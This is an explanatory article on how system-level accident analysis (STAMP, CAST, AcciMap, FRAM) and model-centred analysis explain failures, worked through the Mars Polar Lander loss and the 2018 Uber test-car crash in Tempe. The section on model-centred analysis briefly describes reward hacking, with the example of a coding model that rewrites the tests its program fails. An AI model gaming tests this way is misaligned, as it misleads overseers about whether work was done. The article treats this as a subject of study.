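# What system analyses of deployed AI failures have found

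## How system analysis explains a failure without asking what the AI wanted

A system analysis of an AI failure explains the harm through interactions between people, organisations, technology and rules. It treats the AI as one component among several, without reference to what the AI wanted. The approach comes from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft. Researchers now apply it to driverless cars, hospital warning software, chatbots and AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often with little supervision). Model-centred analysis instead explains a failure through the AI model's objective, training data, internal workings or behaviour in tests.

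Until the 1960s, accident investigators mostly looked for one root cause, and usually for a person to blame (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, 2019). As technology grew more complex, attention shifted to management, then to regulators and governments. In 1997 the engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed that people at every level of a system share responsibility for its safety, and that accidents arise from a network of contributing factors. Nancy Leveson built on his work in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), which introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of a system, and a broken part is only one way control can fail.

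### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traced the probable cause to the software that shut down the engines.

The lander used rocket engines for the last part of its descent, and they had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the craft from tipping over. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs detected contact with the ground. But when the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute, the movement could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, stored "touchdown" after two positive readings in a row, and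 kept that value after the false signal ended.

At 40 metres the software began to act on what it had stored. It first checked for faulty sensors by testing whether any was signalling touchdown at that moment. None was, so all three passed. The stored value was still "touchdown", so the software cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

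No flight data confirm this, because the project had decided not to have the lander transmit during the descent. The board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt about this one, and the tests support it. Engineers put a lander built for a 2001 mission into a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures and unfolded its legs twice. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines. A second inquiry, reported in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, thought the engines almost certainly shut down early if the lander reached the final descent.

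Leveson claims that every component in this case met its specified requirements. Whether the software did depends on which requirements are used. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited any use of the sensor data until the last metres of the descent, but engineers did not carry that prohibition over into the software specification. The code met the software specification but not the spacecraft's requirements, and JPL's board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented".

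A chemical reactor accident in England, which Leveson also describes, is a clearer example. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told to make the program sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. Just after catalyst had entered the reactor, as the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The program sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

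Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but its safety depends on the plant around it. If the same holds for AI models, a model that is safe in one hospital may not be safe in another.

### Control loops and safety constraints

STAMP starts from the safety constraint, a limit that the system's behaviour must not cross. For the lander, the constraint was that the engines must keep firing until a leg touches the ground. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the enforcement of a constraint as a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts on a process and uses feedback from it to update a model of the process's current state. This is called the process model, or the mental model if the controller is human. The controller bases its next action on this model,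 so if the model is wrong, the action can be harmful even when the controller reasons correctly.

On the lander, the touchdown software was the controller and the descent was the process. The software acted through the engines and got feedback from the leg sensors and a radar that measured altitude. For this purpose, its picture of the process was a single stored value, either "landed" or "not landed". The loop failed at this value, which was set to "landed" while the craft was still 40 metres up. The software then applied its rule correctly to the wrong value.

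A control loop can also fail at any other point. The rule for choosing actions may be wrong. Feedback may be false, missing or too late to be useful. Sensors and actuators can malfunction. STPA, the STAMP-based method for finding hazards before an accident, turns this into a procedure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) explains that the analyst takes each control action and asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong or mistimed.

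Loops are also layered. Project managers control engineers' work through budgets, staffing and reviews, and they too depend on feedback. According to JPL's board, that feedback failed several times on the lander project. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but reviewers didn't consider them when they went through the touchdown code two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not present. In June 1998 a test of the assembled craft might have exposed the fault, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but nobody repeated the leg deployment. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 specialists listed an early touchdown signal among the ways the lander could fail, but they were satisfied by the contractor's description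 of the software and its testing.

The board thought a shortage of money and people lay behind all this. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of the previous one. Much of the contractor's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas had one person each. The board judged that these conditions broke down communication between groups. That seems reasonable, but nobody could test it by running the project again with a larger staff, the way engineers could test the legs by unfolding them again in a vacuum chamber.

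The decision to transmit nothing during the descent also left the engineers of later landers without feedback. The board called that decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme as a whole.

### People's reasons and the AI's goals

The sensors, the stored value and the rule are enough to explain the lander's failure, without saying that its software wanted to stop the engines. A system analysis of an AI failure is intention-free in the same way. The analyst records what information reached the AI system, what came out, what other software did with the output and who could have noticed a mistake, and ascribes no goals to the AI. This is a choice about how to explain failures, and it leaves open whether some AI systems have anything like goals.

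Explaining a failure without asking what the AI wanted is harder with a modern AI model than with the lander. Engineers could read the lander's representation of the process from a named variable. A neural network rarely has such a variable, so the analyst has to infer the representation from the system's behaviour.

Analysts do look for reasons when they study what people did. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, argues that investigators should find out why an action made sense to the person at the time, rather than judge it by what everyone learned later. O'Reilly's *Put Data in Context*, a chapter from a field guide for investigators, suggests asking how the world looked to the people involved, which cues they got and when, and what they were probably trying to achieve.

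The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how much this can change an explanation. A reactor blew up while operators were restarting it after maintenance. With hindsight they look culpable, because they added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. Leveson reconstructs what they knew. They had no training in start-ups, and they thought alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart. They also thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and nothing in front of them showed how fast the temperature was climbing. Like the plant's designers, they believed that the ethylbenzene they were using to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again.

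Leveson distinguishes two purposes of an investigation, assigning blame and preventing the next accident, in answer to the objection that this kind of analysis excuses everyone. She argues that people looking for someone to blame tend to stop as soon as they find someone suitable. Her example is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the entry led to the turn. They include a captain who skipped a check, a computer that gave no warning that the beacon it had chosen was not the nearest, an airline that had not trained its crews on duplicate names, and the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. All seven fit the facts, so which one a person picks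 as "the cause" may depend more on the person than on the crash.

The argument is also an objection to system analysis. No rule determines how far up the analyst should trace a failure, so stopping at management or the regulator is as much a choice as stopping at the pilot.

### Model-centred analysis

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have names for several ways a model can be at fault. Its objective may be wrong because the developers trained it towards something other than what they cared about. For example, a news service that wants informed readers might train its recommender on clicks. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests that its program fails. The data may change, so that the inputs the model receives in use differ from those it learned from. Oversight may also be weak,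 meaning that the people or programs that grade the model's work cannot tell good work from bad.

Researchers test the model to find such faults. Rismani and colleagues note that researchers long concentrated on a few performance measures, such as accuracy on a test set, and treated a good score as the goal when it was only a stand-in for the risks at issue. Newer evaluations also test the model on data that differs from its training data and on inputs designed to fool it, and measure how fairly it treats different groups.

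Studying the model itself has advantages that system analysis lacks. A researcher can run a model a thousand times, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. This can be done before anyone gets hurt, and a fault in a model matters to every organisation that uses it. Even the lander case gives some support to studying the component. A test engineer on the 2001 lander pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early, released it, and was surprised when the engine shutdown still came prematurely. This revealed the touchdown fault, and adding one line of code to reset the stored value corrected it. Examining the software was a good way to find the repair, but the history of missed reviews and tests explains how an organisation that had already seen the false signals still launched the lander with the fault.

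The two approaches overlap. Weak oversight is as much a fact about institutions as about a model, and when a model has the wrong objective, somebody normally chose it. People disagree about how much an analyst would miss by studying the model alone, and the question can be settled only by examining actual cases.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of what we know about AI failures comes from sources other than STAMP and related methods, and these sources differ in what they can establish about causes.

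Official investigators can interview staff, obtain internal records and order tests, which brings them closer to the events than any other source. But their remit limits what they examine, and they are not always independent. JPL appointed the board that investigated the loss of its own lander, and two consultants who had worked closely on the lander's development assisted the board. Later analysts are also limited to the evidence an investigation reports. The official report on Moerdijk doesn't explain why the plant's control system gave the operators no help during a restart, so Leveson couldn't explain it either.

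Formal accident analyses use named methods such as CAST, the STAMP procedure for analyzing past accidents; AcciMap, a diagram that links decisions across levels from equipment up to government; and FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in linked functions can combine to cause an accident. Analysts often work from documents that others have collected. For *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) assembled 48 public reports on one fatal self-driving car crash, including official findings, company papers and news articles, and coded them for recurring patterns. Work like this can connect scattered facts and point to controls that nobody had examined, but it cannot supply facts missing from the record. A link in a diagram is also an interpretation that no experiment has tested.

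Two analysts may also draw different diagrams of the same failure. Stanton and colleagues, who favour AcciMap, concede that it has no built-in scheme for classifying causes and that this raises concerns about its reliability between analysts. Leveson, who developed STAMP, writes that there are very few scientific comparisons between its hazard-analysis method, STPA, and HAZOP, an older method common in the process industry. The comparison she rates highest concerns the search for hazards at a fertiliser plant, not the explanation of an accident. For now, the case that these methods find more causes seems to rest largely on worked examples.

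A validation study compares an AI system's outputs with what happened, preferably at a site other than where the system was developed. It can show how often the system's warnings were right and how many real cases it missed. These figures are the strongest evidence of poor performance, but they do not show why the system performs poorly, or whether staff acted on its warnings and patients were harmed as a result.

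Auditors check a system against a standard, such as equal treatment of two groups. They can show a disparity from the system's outputs alone. If they can also see the training data and what the model was trained to predict, they may be able to trace the disparity to a particular design decision, and even test a different one.

Fieldwork, which means watching and interviewing people at work, is the best way to learn who phones whom when an alarm goes off, or which warnings staff have stopped reading. It usually covers few sites, so it reveals little about how common a problem is. Interviews are also limited to what people report about their work. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about managing the risks of machine learning and collected their first reactions to STPA. The practitioners saw value in its structure but doubted that it would fit the pace of their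 industry. These reactions are not evidence of how well the method works.

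## The 2018 Uber test vehicle crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped the car with its own sensors and driving software. Uber was still developing the software, so a safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over when it failed.

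The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash and published its main findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigation did not use STAMP or a related method. Investigators had the car's recorded data, video of the road and of the safety driver, company documents and interviews. They checked the recorded speeds against Volvo's separate recorders and found that they agreed, but they depended on data Uber supplied to determine how the software had classified Herzberg.

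### The last 5.6 seconds

The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted where the object would go by combining a goal typical of that category with the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

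Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Investigators reconstructed the sequence in a technical document, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and again in the main report:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path, and what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; first detection, by radar |
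| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
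| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Safety driver turns the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software could recognise this movement only by comparing her successive positions, which it discarded each time it reclassified her. Without that history, it treated her as standing still. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. In both cases, it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

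The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian and failed to predict where she was going. The NTSB attributes both failures to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains the failed prediction, but it does not obviously explain the misclassification.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the planned swerve was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed its response for one second. Uber told investigators that it added this pause because the software might often detect hazards that did not exist, and the car would then manoeuvre violently for no reason. During the pause, the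 software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert her that the pause had begun.

After the pause, the car would brake as hard as those two limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver turned the wheel almost at the moment of the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

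### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have done

The NTSB gives enough figures to estimate how much the suppression mattered. In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 43.2 to 39.0 mph because it was approaching a planned right turn. At those speeds it covered about 22.3 metres.

Suppose that it had instead braked at a constant 7 metres per second squared from the start of those 22.3 metres. The starting speed, 43.2 mph, is 19.3 metres per second. The speed *v* after a distance *d* at a constant deceleration *a* follows from

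*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad* = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 61,

which gives 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, the braked car would have carried about a fifth as much.

In this calculation, the brakes reach full force at once, which Uber's second limit did not allow. Under that limit, 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time that remained. The car would then have hit her at between 31 and 35 mph, depending on how much it was already slowing for the turn. Removing the one-second pause would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also let the brakes come on faster.

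The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that road, and braking at that rate without the suppression delay would have stopped the car a metre or two short of the pedestrian. By the time the suppression ended, even instant braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

All of these figures leave out brake delays and Herzberg's movement. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reached her about 0.4 seconds later than the real one did, and a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about two feet in that time. Macrae cites a press account of a police calculation that she needed only 2.1 more feet to be clear of the car. These distances are too close to tell whether the car would have hit her at 17 mph or just missed her.

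### The protections Uber had removed

The Volvo's factory-installed system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake automatically if the driver did nothing. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes weren't designed to choose between commands from two systems.

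Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It had also designed the pedestrian detection for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that until about a second before impact. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, independently tested the same model on a track at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its severity. Macrae writes that it would likely have prevented a fatal collision, which seems a little stronger than simulations and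 a track test can support.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, and gave both tasks to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second person might have spotted a hazard, and the driver might have been less willing to watch television in front of a colleague.

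On the night of the crash, the safety driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. Investigators found from the video that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the impact, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes.

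Uber banned phone use and could have caught the driver ignoring the ban, since a camera in the car was filming her. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. From the recordings they did watch, they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's recordings. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

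In STAMP's terms, this control loop had a sensor but no feedback. The camera recorded the driver's attention, but the people who could have corrected lapses did not receive the information. They believed that drivers watched the road.

The NTSB had good reason to think this picture would be wrong. It reviewed research on automation complacency, which is the decline in people's attention when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. Psychologists have found this decline in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the safety driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control.

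### The company and the state

The self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The group also lacked a safety management system, which is a company-wide set of procedures for finding risks, deciding who is responsible for them and checking that the precautions work. Airlines have used such systems for years.

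One unmanaged risk was that people cross roads where there is no crosswalk. Uber knew this and trained its drivers to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told the NTSB that they met them routinely. But the software assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The NTSB groups these failures under "inadequate safety culture". Its evidence for the individual failures is strong, but they explain the crash better than the phrase does. For example, a driver could keep using her phone because no one watched the recordings. The agency also cites Uber's habit of neglecting its drug-testing policy. This reflects how the company treated its rules, but it did not contribute to the crash, as the agency found that drugs did not impair the driver.

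Arizona required very little of Uber. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing with a person in the car had to follow only federal law and ordinary state laws and regulations. A company testing an empty car had to send the state a written statement that it met some basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking the statement. Uber always had someone in the car, so it sent nothing. Federal regulators invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, but did not require one or publish any evaluation of those they received. By late 2019 they had received 16, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver.

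The effect stricter rules would have had is less clear. The NTSB favours an application process like those in California and Pennsylvania, but acknowledges that nobody has measured whether either state's rules reduce crashes.

### Macrae's five domains of risk

The NTSB lists causes and contributing factors. Macrae wanted to know how such factors reinforce one another, and whether they might recur in other AI systems. Of the 48 documents he coded, 18 came from the NTSB's files, 7 from Uber and 23 from the press. He sorted what he found into 24 patterns and the patterns into five domains:

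- **Structural** risks come from the way parts of a system depend on each other, so that one failure leads to the next.
- **Organisational** risks come from weak supervision, missing expertise and missing procedures.
- **Technological** risks come from what the equipment cannot do, or what its designers have prevented it from doing.
- **Epistemic** risks come from gaps in what people know about the system and in how they learn from its behaviour.
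- **Cultural** risks come from shared values and assumptions.

The jaywalking case exemplifies an epistemic pattern that Macrae calls "insensitivity to experience". Drivers kept encountering people in the road, and Uber used that experience to train more drivers, but the software's designers apparently made no use of it. Macrae connects this to an organisational pattern, "governance gaps", because without a safety management system, nobody was responsible for passing on what drivers learned to the people who wrote the software. This is a plausible interpretation, and readers can check each step against the NTSB's official record, the source of all these facts.

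The evidence for a second epistemic pattern, "learning lag", is weaker because it comes from journalists' sources within Uber. According to a press report that Macrae cites, one test car drove onto a pavement and another nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane, and for several days nobody at Uber reviewed either event. An experienced manager eventually followed up on them and complained that the company had more cars on the road than it had people to study their mistakes. A few days before Herzberg's death, the same manager recommended that Uber "not drive the cars more than is necessary". Macrae concludes that a company should operate an experimental system only as much as it can learn from, which seems sensible even if some details of the story are wrong.

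Macrae's analysis of the removal of the second person relies on both the NTSB and press reports. He classes the removal, which the NTSB documented, as "supervisory degradation", an organisational pattern. He links it to a cultural pattern, "performative production", in which a company works to improve a public number that is a poor measure of its product's quality. Here the number was miles driven without human control. According to press reports, Uber's leaders wanted more of these miles, and this led to the switch to one driver. Uber told the NTSB that one driver per car meant more cars, which is consistent with the press reports but doesn't establish why the company wanted more cars.

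The press and the NTSB also differ over why the car would not brake hard. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. Journalists reported that in November 2017 the company set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and disabled emergency braking a few days later. They also reported that managers wanted to impress a new chief executive on a test drive. Both accounts may be true, since braking hard for a false alarm is uncomfortable for the passenger and dangerous for the car behind. Uber needed better perception software if the problem was false alarms, but it needed someone with the authority to refuse if the company was trading safety for comfort.

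Macrae cites a press report that in the weeks before the crash, Uber's cars disengaged from automatic driving every one to three miles. This fits poorly with complacency as an explanation. Complacency is supposed to arise when a machine hardly ever fails, and a driver who has to take over every few minutes has little reason to relax. But the average may not apply to this route, since the car had driven for 19 minutes without any intervention on the night of the crash.

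Macrae also relies on press reports for much of what he writes about Uber's choice of Arizona for its light regulation, its neglect of computer simulation and its staff's reluctance to raise concerns. He describes these reports as well sourced, with many drawing on several company insiders and some on leaked emails. He calls his framework provisional because it comes from one crash. Its technological and organisational domains rest mostly on official findings, while its cultural domain depends heavily on journalism. The cultural patterns would also be the hardest for an investigator to confirm, which matters to anyone applying the framework elsewhere.

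### The dispute over blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

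The agency does not assign fault, and US law bars lawyers from using its reports in civil suits for damages. Its six recommendations also look quite different from the probable cause it identified. It addressed them to federal regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber, and none to safety drivers.

Only the safety driver was criminally charged. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

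Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the crash to introduce a name for this kind of outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main historical example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instruments the operators relied on were misleading.

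The comparison with Tempe is only partly convincing. The operators at Three Mile Island were paying attention but had bad information. Uber's safety driver had a clear view of the road and could have taken control by touching the brake, but she wasn't looking. She had much less control over the conditions of her job, which Uber chose. She had to watch a car drive itself around the same loop, alone and at night, with no signal when the software was in trouble. The term fits her case better if "control" includes the ability to stay alert for hours with nothing to do than if it means only the ability to brake.

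In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, disputes the NTSB's probable cause. He agrees with almost all of the agency's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing. He argues that if people cannot stay vigilant while supervising reliable automation, then the driver's inattention resulted from the situation Uber had put her in, and it makes no sense to rank it above that situation as a cause. He thinks the NTSB simply picked the human action closest in time to the crash, but even that rule would not single out the driver, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close. He considers "automation complacency" a label that restates the loss of attention and locates it in the driver's mind.

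Green's criticism is partly persuasive, because the NTSB does not explain what makes one factor the probable cause and the others contributory, and its formal statement of causes omits the software's failure. But the NTSB analyzed the software at length elsewhere in the report and found that Uber had not managed the risk of its limitations. Green also attributes the exclamation "Automation complacency!" to the NTSB, when it comes from a separate statement by one board member, Bruce Landsberg.

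His boldest claim is that the driver's looking away made no difference, because very few people in her position would have avoided the collision even if they had been watching the road. He argues that it was dark, Herzberg wore dark clothes and came from the side, and nobody expects a pedestrian there. The NTSB disagrees, calculating that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to brake. The calculation rests partly on a night-time test in which a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague with a bicycle and could see her from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary driver would have seen.

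The NTSB's estimate that a driver coming out of the bend had 1.9 seconds to react and still stop in time was cautious. The agency took the 3.9 seconds between the bend and the impact and apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes. But a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed, so the NTSB's own distance and braking rate give the driver about 2.6 seconds. A driver who reacted too late to stop could still have changed the outcome. Hard braking that began only one second before impact would have slowed the car to 12 or 13 mph, if the brakes responded at once.

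Green's claim also weakens his case against Uber. If watching the road would not have helped, neither would a camera that made sure drivers watched it. He could reply that supervising automation slows people's reactions even when their eyes are on the road, and he cites research that supports this. But then the stronger criticism is that Uber relied on a safety driver for emergencies at all, which holds whether or not the driver was watching television.

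### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, according to the NTSB, it had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed. The software could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed the one-second suppression, and the car would now brake in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. Braking could also build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed in the example above to about 22 or 23 mph.

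Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Two technical obstacles had led the companies to switch them off, and both were solved within nine months. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. This version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The result shows that Uber had repaired the faults that mattered that night, but it is weaker evidence about other situations, because Uber's engineers knew the details of this crash when they made the repairs. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it had tested this only at low speed. It remained unknown whether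 the new settings would have caused needless hard braking at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had been testing in Tempe.

Uber put a second person back in each car. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. It created a safety department separate from the development teams, hired experienced people to run it, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Uber did not expect to finish its safety management system until 2024.

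Pennsylvania also published new guidance in 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. The guidance asks companies testing above 25 mph to have a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver extra training. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still test there as Uber had.

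## CAST, AcciMap and FRAM applied to the same crash

The NTSB investigated the Uber crash in Tempe without a formal accident-analysis method, but other researchers have applied several to it. In the widest comparison, Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton and his colleagues applied eight. The UK had national bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for roads, where about 1,700 people die each year. In 2018 the government gave the RAC Foundation, a transport research organisation, £480,000 to try new ways of investigating road collisions, and the foundation commissioned Stanton to recommend a method. His team chose the Uber crash because they wanted a method that would work for automated cars as well as ordinary ones. The NTSB was still investigating, so they relied on its short preliminary report and on news websites.

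### AcciMap

To build an AcciMap, the analyst first lists everyone who shared responsibility for safety and arranges them by level in a chart called an Actor Map, with the equipment and its surroundings at the bottom and governments near the top. Stanton and colleagues placed 19 actors on eight levels. The analyst then writes each actor's contributions to the accident, including failures to act, in boxes at that actor's level and draws arrows to show which contributions influenced others. The Uber AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events. Finally, the analyst looks at every level for changes that could prevent a similar accident. The Uber analysis produced 21 recommendations.

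The arrows can lead to causes far from the car. Uber had planned to test in California, but regulators there revoked its vehicle registrations in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test in his state. The analysis also covers the street, which a researcher studying only the driving software would have had no reason to examine. The central reservation where the victim crossed had a paved area that looked like a pedestrian crossing and lay on the direct route to a homeless shelter, and the signs directing pedestrians to the real crossing were small and unlit. One recommendation is therefore for city planners to fence off central reservations that are not part of a crossing.

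The 21 recommendations are less varied than that number implies. Two of them, for new standards on vehicle automation and on road testing, are counted twice because they appear at both the international and the national level. Three others call for governments to create laws and permits, and three more call for regulators to enforce them.

### CAST

A CAST analyst considers many of the same people but asks who should have controlled whom. The analyst sets out the levels of the system and names the accident and the hazards that led to it. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing control passing down through laws, training or commands to the brakes, and feedback passing up through inspections, reports or sensor readings. For each controller, the analyst works out which actions were unsafe and why. The reasons fall into three groups: the controller did not enforce a safety constraint,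 its action was not carried out properly, or its feedback was poor or missing. Finally, the analyst examines the most important controllers more closely, including their mistaken beliefs, as Leveson did with the operators at Moerdijk, and proposes remedies.

In the Uber crash, the safety driver was one controller. Her constraint was that the car must not hit anyone, and she could enforce it by braking or steering. Her feedback came from watching the road and from the car's alarm. Her picture of the road went out of date whenever she looked down, and the alarm came too late to correct it. The analyst would then move up a level and ask what Uber's supervisors believed about the driver.

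Stanton and colleagues found failures at every level. No international standards for safe vehicle automation existed, and federal and state governments had no rules for testing it. Local government had built the misleading paved area. Uber's training did not guard against phone use, and the car did not warn the driver about the pedestrian. They concluded that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback.

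They also had to find a place for Volvo, which had let Uber's engineers switch off its braking system. Volvo was Uber's supplier and partner, neither above nor below Uber, so they put it under "international context" with the missing standards. They list this among CAST's weaknesses, because the method assumes a hierarchy and real organisations do not always form one.

### FRAM

FRAM starts from the idea that people and machines never do a task in exactly the same way twice, and that this variation is normal and often necessary. The analyst lists the functions the system performs, such as watching the road or classifying objects, and draws each one as a hexagon whose corners stand for its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Lines from the output of one function to the corners of others show how the functions depend on each other. The analyst then judges how much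 each function varies, looks for places where several variations could combine into something dangerous, and proposes ways to monitor or reduce the variation.

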